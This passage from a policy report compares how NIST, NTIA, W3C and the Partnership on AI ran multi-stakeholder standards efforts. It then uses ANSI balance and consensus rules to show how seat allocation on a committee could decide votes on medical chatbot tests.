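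Because the EU published its drafts, civil society groups could compare the second and third, see what had moved to the appendix, and protest the same month, before the change was final. Members of the US consortium would have had to keep a similar change confidential until NIST published the results. In Singapore, outsiders can check the finished tools because the code is open, but they can't see why committee members chose those tools because the meetings are confidential.

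Legal force gave developers a strong reason to read the EU code closely and made their signatures meaningful, but it also gave them more reason to lobby. Japan's voluntary guides attracted no comparable fight, perhaps because a company that dislikes one can ignore it.

Money seems to have affected who could take part, although nobody appears to have measured how much. The EU's rule against paying participants was harder on small groups than on large developers, and the US consortium's rule has the same effect. British grants would cover a small group's time, but only if it proposed a research project.

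The largest gap in the evidence is whether outsiders' involvement made AI systems less dangerous. None of these governments seems to have published a study of this. Japan could run a fairly simple one. It could count the health companies that adopt the new guide, test their chatbots before and after adoption on questions in patients' own words, and compare them with companies that did not use it. The comparison would be imperfect because careful companies are more likely to adopt a guide.

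## How did earlier standards efforts convened by the US government work?

NIST had worked with large groups of outsiders long before it founded the AI consortium. In 2009 it began bringing electricity companies and equipment makers together in a project with an elected board. Since 2012, a NIST centre has built demonstration security systems with technology companies under a contract much like the AI consortium's. In 2013 NIST wrote a cybersecurity framework with industry without enrolling members.

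### The Smart Grid Interoperability Panel

In a smart grid, meters, appliances and power stations exchange data as well as electricity. George Arnold, NIST's smart grid coordinator, told Congress in 2011 that this was difficult in the United States because over 3,200 utilities ran the grid with equipment from hundreds of suppliers (*Empowering Consumers and Promoting Innovation through the Smart Grid*). Much of that equipment could not communicate with other makers' products.

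A 2007 energy law gave NIST the job of coordinating a framework of standards. The law also required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, to start making rules to adopt the standards it thought necessary once it judged that there was "sufficient consensus" on NIST's work. The AI consortium has no comparable link to a regulator.

NIST held three public workshops in 2009, with more than 1,500 participants in all, according to Eisen's *Smart Regulation and Federalism for the Smart Grid* (2013). In November it launched the Smart Grid Interoperability Panel, which was free to join and began with over 370 organisations. By 2012 the panel had 800 organisations and more than 2,000 volunteers, according to a NIST status report (2014).

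The Smart Grid Interoperability Panel sorted its members into 22 stakeholder categories, including residential consumers, three kinds of utility, state and local regulators, and venture capital. Each category elected one member of a 27-seat governing board. Three more seats were open to anyone, and two went to committee chairs. NIST and its contractor, EnerNex, organised the first election quickly. *Smart Grid Interoperability Panel Governing Board, request for nominations* (2009), published in the Federal Register on 28 October, set a deadline of 6 November for candidates who wanted to be sure of consideration for the ballot. EnerNex's evaluation team checked who was eligible. NIST reported that only 17 of the 22 categories elected someone in the first vote.

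The panel identified gaps and asked an established standards body to fill each one, rather than writing standards itself. It then voted on whether to list the result in its Catalog of Standards. Listing required approval from 75% of the board and then from 75% of the members who voted. The first six entries each received over 90% of the members' vote, according to Power Magazine's *Smart Grid Panel Approves First Six Standards*.

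One of those six defined how to describe a customer's energy use. Without it, every company making an energy-saving app would have had to agree on terms with each utility separately, which could mean 32,000 arrangements for ten companies and 3,200 utilities. In 2010 the panel asked for a standard quickly, and the North American Energy Standards Board finished one that December. The panel's board approved it in January 2011, and the members approved it by that summer. A companion standard on exchanging the data followed at the end of the year. In January 2012 the government announced the Green Button, which let customers download their energy data, and California's three big private utilities built it on these standards.

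This is the panel's clearest success, partly because California and Texas already required utilities to give customers electronic access to their data, so the standard was certain to have users. The panel also kept the task small by defining a shared vocabulary and leaving most of its uses to later standards.

### Utilities, regulators and the vote at FERC

NIST asked FERC in October 2010 to consider five families of standards. They were mature and widely used, but nearly everyone who commented opposed making them mandatory. Some said NIST had sent them before its own approval procedures were ready. In July 2011 FERC found too little consensus and declined to start making rules, though it praised the panel and encouraged companies to join.

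Eisen considers this a good result because it left states free to act first and avoided a fight over federal power. A less generous reading is that companies were happy to help choose standards as long as nobody could enforce them. A developer that helps NIST write a test for medical chatbots might similarly object when a regulator proposes to require the test.

Utilities also complained about the voting, which an outside committee of 15 executives, academics and others examined in NIST's *Smart Grid Advisory Committee (SGAC) Report* (2012). Equipment vendors and similar companies made up about half of the members, enough to block any standard but not to pass one alone. Utilities and state and local regulators together made up about 10%. If everyone voted, a standard could pass with 90% support even if every company that would have to install it and every official who would have to approve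 the cost voted against it.

The committee's main finding was that utilities and regulators participated too little, mostly because they lacked staff. A vendor could send a specialist to the one group that affected its product, but a utility had to follow nearly all the groups.

This evidence comes largely from the people who were complaining. The committee mainly interviewed utilities and regulators on these questions, and its vice-chair worked for the utilities' trade association. It also seems to have understated the utilities' representation, since it reported that private and public utilities shared one board seat and the 2009 notice lists three. But the membership figures support the basic complaint, and almost all of the unhappy interviewees still agreed that the process had improved.

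### What happened when members had to pay

Offering free membership was expensive for the government. Arnold reported that NIST's smart grid work received $17 million from the 2009 economic stimulus and $15.6 million in regular appropriations over three years. Much of this money paid for contractors who ran the panel. The stimulus money was due to run out in 2011, and NIST wanted industry to take over.

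The panel became an independent non-profit, SGIP 2.0, which began operating in April 2013. McDonald's *SGIP 2.0 Business Sustainment Plan* set out annual fees from $250 for a tiny organisation that only observed to $22,500 for a full member with revenue of at least $1 billion. The planners had dropped an earlier scheme with three tiers of dues after complaints that members would have to pay for influence. They hoped to raise between $4.25 million and $8 million in 2013 from dues, sponsors, government and foundations, and noted that they had no start-up funding.

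Membership fell by about three-quarters. The new body had just over 190 members in May 2013, according to NIST's *Smart Grid National Coordination*. Dues brought in a little over $1 million, more than half of its funding, so its total income was probably around $2 million at most, half the planners' lowest target. *SGIP Update* (Boynton and Prochaska, 2014) put membership at 193 a year later. By May 2017 there were 112 members, according to a profile by TTC (2017), a Japanese standards organisation.

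The fall was less serious than it looks, because many of the original 800 had registered for free and probably contributed little, and some of the most urgent work was finished by then. The fees can't fully explain it either, since a non-profit with a budget under $500,000 could join as a full member for $750, although an organisation that had joined out of curiosity now needed a manager to approve the payment.

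Federal money never stopped completely. NIST supported the new body through a cooperative agreement. NIST's *Smart Grid Interoperability Standards Cooperative Agreement Program* (2015) offered up to $2.1 million over three years, with annual payments falling from $900,000 to $500,000, and required the winner to plan how to support itself. The panel won the award in November 2015, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Smart Grid Interoperability Panel (SGIP) wins NIST funding opportunity* (2015). In 2017 it merged into the larger Smart Electric Power Alliance, which had about 1,000 members of its own, according to Daily Energy Insider's *SEPA, SGIP announce plans to merge*. NIST now gives the alliance grants for specific projects.

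Representation changed along with the funding. In a letter to members, SGIP (2014) announced that five broad interest categories would replace the old stakeholder categories, and that the board would shrink from 27 directors to 12. The leaders wrote that a balanced board remained desirable but "cannot be viewed as a fundamental right of representation". Residential consumers, who once had their own seat, now shared two seats with factories, universities and government agencies. A smaller board can make decisions more easily, but a small consumer group had little chance of winning one of those two seats.

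The catalogue grew from six standards in July 2011 to 56 by May 2013, mostly before the change. After that, the work continued on a smaller scale. The panel started projects on weather data and on testing equipment for substations, and TTC counted eight white papers in 2015 and five in 2016.

### Who used the smart grid standards

NIST said in 2014 that Japan, South Korea, China and the European Union had used its framework to develop their own plans, and that utilities and vendors used it as general guidance. It gave no figures for how many products followed the standards.

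Testing was the weak point. The panel published a manual for testing programmes in 2010, and NIST announced that a later edition had become a national standard. But *Review of Smart Grid Standards for Testing and Certification Landscape Analysis* (Song, Nguyen and Gopstein, 2019) examined 240 smart grid standards and found that only a small percentage had testing and certification programmes. A utility could therefore ask for a device that met a standard and have no independent way to check that it did.

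Avi Gopstein, who managed NIST's smart grid programme, compared this with Wi-Fi in Route Fifty's *NIST updates smart grid framework* (2021). He said Wi-Fi works on everyone's phone because an industry alliance sets performance requirements and tests products against them, but "for interoperability, we don't have that". He was speaking more than 11 years after the panel's launch. The successor body has since published a NIST-funded catalogue of test programmes, which started with eight programmes covering over 44 standards, according to PowerPulse's *SEPA releases industry shortcut for smart grid test programs*.

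### The Cybersecurity Framework

On 12 February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to lead the writing of a voluntary framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power, banking and water. NIST had 240 days to produce a preliminary version and a year to finish. Wollman, the NIST official who wrote the 2014 smart grid report, called the smart grid programme an "example playbook" for this effort, but NIST left out the programme's panel, elections and membership.

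Participation was voluntary. NIST published a request for information two weeks after the order and held five workshops between April and November, in Washington, Pittsburgh, San Diego, Dallas and Raleigh. In Nextgov's *NIST cyber framework depends on you* (2013), an official said that NIST asked for feedback, presented it at a workshop, put the results online and used them for the next draft. NIST released an early draft in July. In October, it opened a 45-day comment period on the preliminary framework, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Framework* (2014). A government shutdown delayed that version by about two weeks, but NIST published the final one on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

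NIST paid for its own staff, and participants paid for their own time and travel. Participants did not vote, so NIST decided what went into each draft, much as NIST's manager does in the AI consortium. But anyone could read the drafts and see whether a comment had changed them. Participation was open but unequal, because a bank could send someone to all five cities and a small water company probably could not.

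NIST could work quickly in large part because the task did not require it to invent a way of measuring how secure an organisation was. NIST (2014) described the framework as based on existing standards, guidelines and practices. It organises them under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For example, a hospital can look up "respond", see that it should have a plan for handling an attack, and find existing standards that explain how to write one.

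NIST also had the practical advantage of not being a regulator, which it listed as the first answer to "Why NIST?" in its May 2013 slides.

The framework became well known, but evidence about its use is patchy. NIST has often cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 30% of US organisations used it in 2015. President Trump required federal agencies to use it in 2017, so part of its later adoption was not voluntary. In 2022, eight years after the framework was published, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the responsible agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. An organisation can also say it uses the framework after only rearranging its existing policies under the five headings, and a count of users would not show how many suffered fewer attacks.

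### The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence

NIST founded the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence in 2012 with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County, where it is based. Its staff and partner companies take a common security problem, build a working solution in a laboratory from products already on sale, and publish instructions for copying it.

A project starts with a public description of the problem, which anyone can comment on. NIST then invites companies to send letters of interest listing the components they can supply. The companies it selects sign a CRADA and lend products and engineers without payment. Federal money covers most of the centre's own costs. The AI consortium's founding notice follows this procedure closely, and NIST copied some of the wording, including the promise to start once letters covered all the necessary "components".

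That promise makes more sense at the centre, where NIST can see when it has a supplier for each part a design needs, such as a firewall, a login system and a device manager. AI safety has no equally clear list of parts, so it is much harder to tell when a consortium has all the "components" it needs.

The centre's first guide showed how to protect patients' records when doctors use phones and tablets. NIST published a draft in July 2015 and the final version in July 2018. Like later guides, it has a summary for managers, a volume on the design and its risks, and a volume of installation instructions. A larger project dealt with "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request instead of trusting anyone already inside. NIST invited partners in October 2020 and published the final guide in June 2025. By then, 24 companies had helped build 19 example systems.

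These projects are slow, but outsiders can judge the results. Each guide names the companies and products involved, and a hospital's engineers can follow the instructions and see whether the system works. The AI consortium has published nothing comparable, but it could build a mock hospital in the same way and publish instructions for running a chatbot in it.

The centre's model clearly favours suppliers. A company that lends its product gets it into a government guide, which its salespeople can point to even though NIST says inclusion is not an endorsement. Hospitals and other users can advise through open "communities of interest", but the companies that sign the contracts do most of the building. It is also hard to find out how many organisations have copied a design, because NIST does not seem to publish a count and download figures would be a poor substitute.

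### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST returned to the open method for its first major AI guidance. A law that took effect in January 2021 gave it two years to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked for information that July, held three workshops, published a concept paper and two drafts, and released the final text on 26 January 2023. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. As before, NIST paid only its own costs.

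The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Measure" is the difficult one, and NIST acknowledged in the text that industry had no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness. A hospital that follows the framework will know to test its chatbot for dangerous advice, but won't learn which questions to ask it or how many failures are too many. NIST founded the AI consortium later that year partly to fill this gap.

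Use of the framework is again hard to measure. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a reason to adopt it by offering a possible legal defence to those that find and fix their own violations while following the framework's generative AI profile.

| Effort | Who took part | Who paid | Time taken | Main output | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Grid Interoperability Panel | Up to 800 organisations in 22 categories; about 190 once dues began | Federal government, then members and government | About 20 months from launch to first catalogue entries | Catalogue of 56 standards by 2013 | Green Button; foreign plans; few testing programmes |
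| Cybersecurity Framework | Anyone who commented or came to a workshop | NIST; participants bore their own costs | One year | Voluntary framework | Estimate of 30% of US organisations in 2015; required for federal agencies since 2017 |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | Companies under CRADAs; users as advisers | Mainly federal government; companies lend products and staff | Three years for the first guide, nearly five for zero trust | Working examples with instructions | No public count of copies |
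| AI Risk Management Framework | Over 240 organisations that commented | NIST; participants bore their own costs | 18 months | Voluntary framework | Cited in state law; no reliable count of users |

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Electrical engineers have agreed units, so if two meters give different readings of the kilowatt-hours a house has used, a laboratory can compare both with a reference instrument and find which is wrong. No instrument can settle a disagreement between two nurses about whether a chatbot's advice was dangerous. An AI consortium has to agree on what it is measuring before it can agree on a standard, and members with a stake in the result will argue about both.

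This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. The smart grid panel mostly worked on whether devices could exchange data, and in 2012 its advisers were still asking for research on how to measure interoperability and security. Cybersecurity, like AI, has no unit of safety, so NIST listed good practices instead, and it did the same in the AI Risk Management Framework. An AI safety institute can't rely on such lists for long, because its main job is to test systems.

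Smart grid standards also had buyers. The stimulus law put over $4.5 billion into smart grid projects, and utilities received about 95% of the first round of awards. They were going to buy meters anyway and would use them for years, so they had good reason to care whether the meters would work with later equipment. Most hospitals have no deadline for buying a chatbot, and they can often switch to another model fairly cheaply. Even with committed buyers, most smart grid standards had no testing programme a decade later. If an AI consortium publishes a method and relies on a market in testing to develop, that could take a long time.

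The biggest difference with AI is how fast it changes. The energy-data standard took at most 18 months from the panel's request to the members' vote, which is quick for a standard. A developer that updates its chatbot every three months would release six versions in that time. If the standard for chatbots were a fixed set of 300 published questions, the later versions might pass simply because the developer had trained them on those questions.

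A standard for describing a chatbot's failures would stay useful much longer, because it need not change with the model. A procedure for collecting new questions from patients and scoring the chatbot's answers would also last. Frequent model updates make such a procedure more valuable, since a hospital could require its supplier to repeat the test after each one.

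## Why have some multi-stakeholder efforts broken down?

In the smart grid and cybersecurity projects, most participants wanted NIST to produce something usable. Other attempts to bring companies and their critics together went worse. Privacy groups walked out of US government talks on facial recognition in 2015. The web's main standards body gave up on a "Do Not Track" signal in 2019, and in 2020 the digital-rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profits. In all three cases, companies could carry on as before if the talks produced nothing.

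### Facial recognition and the question of consent

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which, like NIST, is part of the Department of Commerce, announced the facial recognition talks in December 2013. The goal, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" for companies. Companies could choose whether to adopt the code, but regulators could enforce it against any company that publicly promised to follow it. Participants met eleven times between February 2014 and June 2015. They received good technical advice, including a talk by a NIST scientist on how well software guesses people's ages.

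Privacy advocates and industry participants disagreed about when companies should need people's permission to identify them by their faces. The advocates wanted permission to be required in many situations, but industry participants could not agree on a single concrete one. The advocates could not even get agreement that people should be able to walk down a public street without unknown companies tracking them and identifying them by name. On 16 June 2015, all nine advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew in a joint statement on the website of the digital-rights group EFF (2015). They pointed out that people cannot change the dimensions of their face the way they can change a password.

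The industry refused even though many companies already asked for customers' consent. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law, one of the nine, said that most leading companies turned facial recognition on only for customers who chose it, partly because of state laws. He is quoted in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* as saying that the trade associations took a less protective position than the companies they represented. An association probably has to defend what any of its members might want to do later, as well as what most of them do now. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw from the NTIA*, argued on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America that companies had no incentive to accept limits on their current or future business, since no law would follow if they refused.

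After the walkout, an industry group said that it could still reach consensus on transparency, notice, data security and some control over sharing, according to AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015). The remaining participants did reach consensus. They met three more times and published a document on those subjects in June 2016, but it included no rule on consent.

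NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* consists mostly of things that companies "are encouraged" to do. For example, a shopping centre that wants to recognise customers by name as they walk in is encouraged to put up a notice and to consider beforehand whether enrolment should be voluntary, but it could then enrol everyone anyway. The recommendations also encourage it to give customers some control if it wants to share their facial measurements with an outside company that does not already have them. They do not apply if it uses the system to catch shoplifters. NTIA's original aim of an enforceable code was largely lost, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to consider something.

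The drafters argued that uses of facial recognition varied too much for detailed rules. This is a fair defence of some of the vagueness, but they could have written a general rule on consent and listed exceptions. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, said 28 months of discussion had left it better informed, according to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*.

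By leaving, the advocates gave up any chance of improving the text, and EFF acknowledged that nobody left in the talks represented consumers. If they had stayed, they might have won firmer wording on notices, but they would have lent their names to a code without the protection they cared about most.

### What did "tracking" mean?

Do Not Track was a more ambitious project, with more official support. In 2007 consumer groups proposed a list modelled on the US register of people whom telemarketers may not call. The idea became a signal that browsers would send to websites to show that the user preferred not to be tracked. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, formed a working group to define the signal and how websites should respond to it.

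Prospects looked good in early 2012. The European Commission hosted one of the group's meetings. At a White House event in February, the major browser makers agreed to build the signal into their browsers, according to W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013). The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, said it expected to support browser signals within nine months.

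Deciding what the signal meant was much harder than engineering it, because the definition would determine how advertising companies could make money. If a woman reads about flights to Lisbon on a newspaper's website and then visits a recipe site, an advertising company that supplies both sites can connect the two visits and show her hotel advertisements next to the recipes.

Privacy advocates wanted the signal to limit what the advertising company could collect about the woman. The alliance's 2013 proposal would have stopped the company from keeping the addresses of the pages she read, but let it keep a conclusion such as "interested in travel", as Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) explains. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student in the group, objected that companies could still profile users under this definition. The alliance and the advocates could agree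 on what the company did and still disagree about whether it was tracking her.

Participants also disagreed about facts. Advertising representatives said that companies needed to keep detailed records for up to seven years for accounting, and for about a year to prove that advertisements had run. The head of the council behind the one-year rule then told the group that the council had waived it when companies requested a waiver for privacy reasons. That answered the factual question, but participants still could not agree on whether to rely on such waivers, because they also had to weigh users' privacy against inconvenience to companies.

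In July 2013 the group's co-chairs rejected the alliance's proposal and chose a different draft as the basis for further work. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) contains the final definition of tracking, which covers collecting data about a person's activity "across multiple distinct contexts" and using it elsewhere. Under the companion rules in *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), the newspaper could still use data about what the woman read on its own site. The advertising company could not connect her visits without her consent, except for a few purposes such as billing, security and limiting how often she saw the same advertisement. The two documents set out a usable compromise, but the advertisers had not accepted it.

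### Who could afford to wait

For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed six people about Do Not Track and similar efforts. By March 2014 the Do Not Track group had 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts, three of whom were privacy advocates. A large company paid more than $68,000 to take part, and a large non-profit paid $7,900. The invited experts paid no fee and were unpaid.

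Time was probably a bigger burden for the advocates. The group held 105 conference calls of about 90 minutes each, or about 158 hours, which is four working weeks. It also met in person in the United States and Europe and exchanged thousands of emails. Company lawyers did all this as part of their jobs. Civil society has a similar problem in internet standards bodies, where CDT (2023) still describes it as a small minority because it has fewer resources.

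The advertising alliance took part alongside its member associations and some of their member companies. Mayer thought they sent so many people to block agreements, since W3C groups decide by consensus. Nobody had clearly defined consensus, which made blocking easier. At an early workshop, participants hummed for the definition of tracking they preferred, and later they voted online.

Advertisers benefited from blocking an agreement because they could already track users. Suppose an advertising company would lose $10 million a year by honouring the Do Not Track signal. The group's deadline for a nearly final text slipped from January 2012 to July 2013, and that 18-month delay would have saved the company $15 million, compared with about $100,000 in W3C fees over the same period. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, told Tene and Hughes that the industry's best strategy was to stall and keep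 tracking.

This explanation leaves out the conflict among companies. In August 2012 Microsoft confirmed that it would switch Do Not Track on by default in its next browser, although the working group had agreed in June that browsers should not do this. Advertisers had been willing to discuss a setting that users had to find and turn on, since most people never would. Microsoft's browsers had roughly half of the desktop market, so its default could have cost advertisers far more than an opt-in setting. All six interviewees described the decision as a disaster for the talks.

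Yet Mayer also noticed that outside events made people more flexible. When Microsoft's decision threatened the negotiations, the advocates made concessions. When browser makers planned to block the cookies that advertisers use to recognise people, the advertisers hinted at concessions too. Each side became more interested in a deal when it seemed to have more to lose from failure. Without a law or a firm deadline, the advertisers usually had little to lose.

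### The resignations

Jonathan Mayer resigned from the Tracking Protection Working Group at the end of July 2013, after ten meetings in person, 78 calls and 7,148 emails. "This is not process: this is the absence of process," he wrote in his resignation letter, reproduced in AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer To ‘Do Not Track’ Working Group*. He complained that the group had no clear rules for making decisions and that the chairs had disregarded its deadline. One colleague replied, in *Re: Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (2013), that the chairs had just taken the most important step in two years by choosing a draft. But advertisers had objected that this draft was too strict, and consumer groups had objected that it was too weak.

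The advertising alliance left the W3C group in September. The alliance's managing director, Mastria (2013), wrote that after two years the group had defined neither "tracking" nor the harm it was supposed to prevent. He also said that W3C was set up to solve technical problems, not to settle public policy questions, and he blamed Peter Swire, who had just stepped down as co-chair, for abandoning the usual procedure.

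Swire (2013) answered the same day. He said the group had spent more time on the alliance's text than on any other proposal, and that people who lose on substance "often blame the procedure". He no longer saw a way to reach a standard that both sides would actively support.

Swire was defending his own record, but Mayer had made similar complaints about procedure from the opposite side, so the rules were probably unclear. Better rules might have ended the argument sooner, but they would not have made advertisers adopt the result, since the alliance left when the chairs finally made a decision.

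In a poll that autumn, a small majority of the 43 people who voted still chose to continue in some form, according to *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt* (2013). Another 66 did not vote.

### A finished signal with no effect

Engineers had largely finished the Do Not Track signal by 2013, and by 2018 all the major browsers could send it, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). Few websites acted on it. Fielding and Singer's specification gives a site a way to report whether it honours the signal, but does not require it to do so. A site that stopped tracking would give up advertising income, which competitors could keep earning by ignoring the signal.

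W3C had faced a similar problem with a standard it published in 2002, which let browsers read websites' privacy policies automatically. Tene and Hughes report that Microsoft's was the only major browser to adopt it, and thousands of websites posted bogus policies to get around the browser's blocking.

W3C closed the Do Not Track group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019). Apple removed the signal from its Safari browser the next month. By then the signal could even reduce privacy, because websites could combine it with other browser characteristics to recognise the user (University of Oxford, 2020).

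### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. By 2020 more than half of its 100-plus members were non-profit, civic or human-rights groups, but one of them, Access Now, resigned over its lack of influence, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

Access Now resigned that October after about a year as a member. It wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role". Access Now also said it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. It wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance and did not expect the Partnership ever to support one.

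The Partnership on AI had members on both sides of the debate over banning facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union had campaigned for bans, while Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition systems. The Partnership published an educational resource on the technology and took no position on whether anyone should use it.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said it was already affecting companies' decisions, and mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a challenge to detect deepfakes. She said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, based on where it could have the most effect.

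Lyons's point about time is reasonable for work such as deepfake detection, where companies and campaigners want much the same thing. It is less convincing on facial recognition, because more meetings would not have reconciled a ban with selling the product. She also declined to name the companies involved in some of the work she cited, so outsiders could not check how much those companies had changed.

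Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to US police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history. Conversations inside the Partnership may have helped, but the timing suggests that the protests mattered more.

The Partnership continued without Access Now. In 2023 it published voluntary guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large AI models, subjects on which its members could agree more easily.

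### Were the failed talks worth having?

Tene and Hughes argue that critics should compare such talks with the realistic alternatives. Congress had debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, so even a slow and quarrelsome group might have achieved more. They also think some of the trouble was specific to W3C, such as its fees. This defence works best for talks that end when they stop making progress. When the Do Not Track group missed its 2013 deadline, Lee Tien of EFF wrote that there was "no shame" in admitting that consensus had failed, but the group stayed open for more than five years afterward.

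Failed talks can also help legislators. Mayer, though frustrated, credited the Do Not Track group with uncovering the issues and showing how far apart the two sides were. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) found one good thing in the weak facial recognition document: it helped make the case for a law. California has since given a similar browser signal, Global Privacy Control, the legal force that Do Not Track lacked. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must treat the signal as a request to stop selling or sharing the user's data.

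But a company can also use talks to delay a law by telling legislators to wait for the outcome. Digital News Asia's *Web Consortium's failures show limits of self-regulation* argues that governments should settle disputed policy questions before engineers work out the technical standard. The advertisers made a similar complaint about W3C, although they wanted to continue in their own forum.

An AI consortium could have the same problem. The developer of the hospital chatbot and the patients' group might agree on how to count dangerous answers, but disagree about whether the hospital must ask patients before a chatbot assesses them. Further tests could show how often the chatbot is wrong, but not whether patients have a right to refuse it. NIST's consortium manager could settle the argument by choosing one side's text, as W3C's chairs did. But the developer could ignore the guidance without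 losing anything if the hospital was already using the chatbot.

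## Who should decide, and how can one group be kept from dominating?

The Do Not Track group never clearly defined consensus, which made it easier to delay decisions. American standards bodies define it and have rules on who votes and how to handle objections. These rules can stop one group from winning every vote, but they are less effective when one group writes most of the drafts.

### The five procedural rules

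When a US agency regulates or buys products, it must normally use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing its own, and must report its reasons if it doesn't. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), a White House instruction to agencies, defines the process that produces these standards by five features.

Openness means that interested parties have meaningful opportunities to take part, without discrimination and under transparent procedures. Balance means involving a broad range of parties, "with no single interest dominating the decision-making". Due process includes adequate notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts, access to other participants' objections, and a fair way to resolve conflicts. An appeals process lets participants take complaints about procedure to someone impartial. Consensus is "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity",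 and the body must consider objections fairly before reaching it.

In an earlier draft of the circular, the Office of Management and Budget promised opportunities to participate "at all stages", but it removed those words after many commenters worried about the burden. This was a loss for patients' groups, because they have the most to offer at the beginning.

The American National Standards Institute turns these principles into detailed requirements for the private organisations it accredits. Under the January 2025 edition of those requirements (ANSI, 2025), an organisation may not unreasonably restrict voting membership on the basis of technical qualifications, so it probably could not exclude a patients' group just for having no engineers. The organisation must try to resolve every objection and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If an objection remains unresolved, the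 voting members must see it and get a chance to change their votes.

The patients' group could then appeal on the grounds that the committee had ignored its objection, but it would have to prove that being ignored had harmed it. If the committee had properly considered the objection and rejected it, the group would have no guaranteed right of appeal, because ANSI requires a right of appeal only for procedural complaints.

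ANSI defines consensus as agreement by "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity", as quoted in LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process* for laser-safety standards. One voting rule ANSI suggests is that a majority of the committee must vote (counting abstentions) and at least two-thirds of those voting must approve (excluding abstentions).

### The limits on each interest category

Under ANSI's rules, no single interest category may make up more than one-third of the committee that votes on a safety-related standard, or a majority of the committee that votes on any other standard. An organisation must consider at least three categories: producers, users and a general-interest group. ANSI also lists others it could add, including consumers, labour and the directly affected public.

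ANSI calls these limits the "historical" criteria for balance and can approve a different formula. An organisation whose committee fails them has to look for more members from the missing groups, but ANSI does not say it must stop work until it finds them. The ban on dominance is stricter, but nobody has to test for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing. A small group therefore has to notice the problem and be willing to accuse its colleagues of it.

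*Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that balance has no generally accepted definition and that practice varies among standards bodies, "sometimes dramatically".

A lack of balance can also create legal risks. Contreras (2019) describes an antitrust case brought by NSS Labs, which tested security software, against AMTSO, a group that sets standards for such tests. Under a 2004 law, plaintiffs who bring antitrust claims against a standards organisation must prove harm to competition, but only if the organisation has open and balanced procedures. The US Justice Department argued in 2019 that the court could not simply assume AMTSO met this condition. AI developers that agreed among themselves on how outsiders may test their models could face a similar question.

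### A vote on a 30-seat committee

Suppose, for illustration, that a consortium has the same mix of members as the 100 applicants in the earlier example: 60% technology companies, 15% universities, 10% deployers, 8% evaluators, 5% civil society groups and 2% unions. If it fills a 30-seat committee in proportion to its membership, then after rounding, technology companies get 18 seats, universities 4, deployers 3, evaluators 2, civil society groups 2 and unions 1.

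For a safety standard, the companies can have at most one-third of the 30 seats, or 10, but they have 18. They would also exceed the looser limit for other standards, which is 15.

The patients' group proposes that every test of a medical chatbot include questions in patients' own words. The 18 companies oppose this because their products would score worse, and the other 12 members support it. If all 30 members vote, the two-thirds rule requires 20 votes, so the proposal fails. The companies then propose a test with only textbook questions, for which they need two more votes. If three of the other members abstain, however, the companies can pass it alone, because 18 is two-thirds of the 27 votes that count.

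Suppose the consortium instead reserves seats by category, with 10 for technology companies, 5 for deployers, 4 each for universities, evaluators and civil society groups, and 3 for unions. The proposal on patients' questions then passes by 20 votes to 10. To get their textbook test approved, the companies now have to persuade 10 of the other 20 members.

| Committee | Companies' seats | Can companies block a proposal alone? | Allies they need to pass their own | Result on patients' questions |
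|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to membership | 18 | Yes | 2 of 12 | Fails, 12–18 |
| At the limit for other standards | 15 | Yes | 5 of 15 | Fails, 15–15 |
| At the limit for safety standards | 10 | No, if everyone else votes in favour | 10 of 20 | Passes, 20–10 |

The one-third limit leaves the other members just enough votes to meet the two-thirds rule. If one supporter of the patients' questions abstains, the proposal gets 19 of 29 votes, or 65.5%, and fails.

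The companies' power to block a standard also depends on whether it counts as safety-related. A test for dangerous medical advice presumably does, but a template for describing training data might not. In that case, the companies could hold 15 seats and block any version they disliked.

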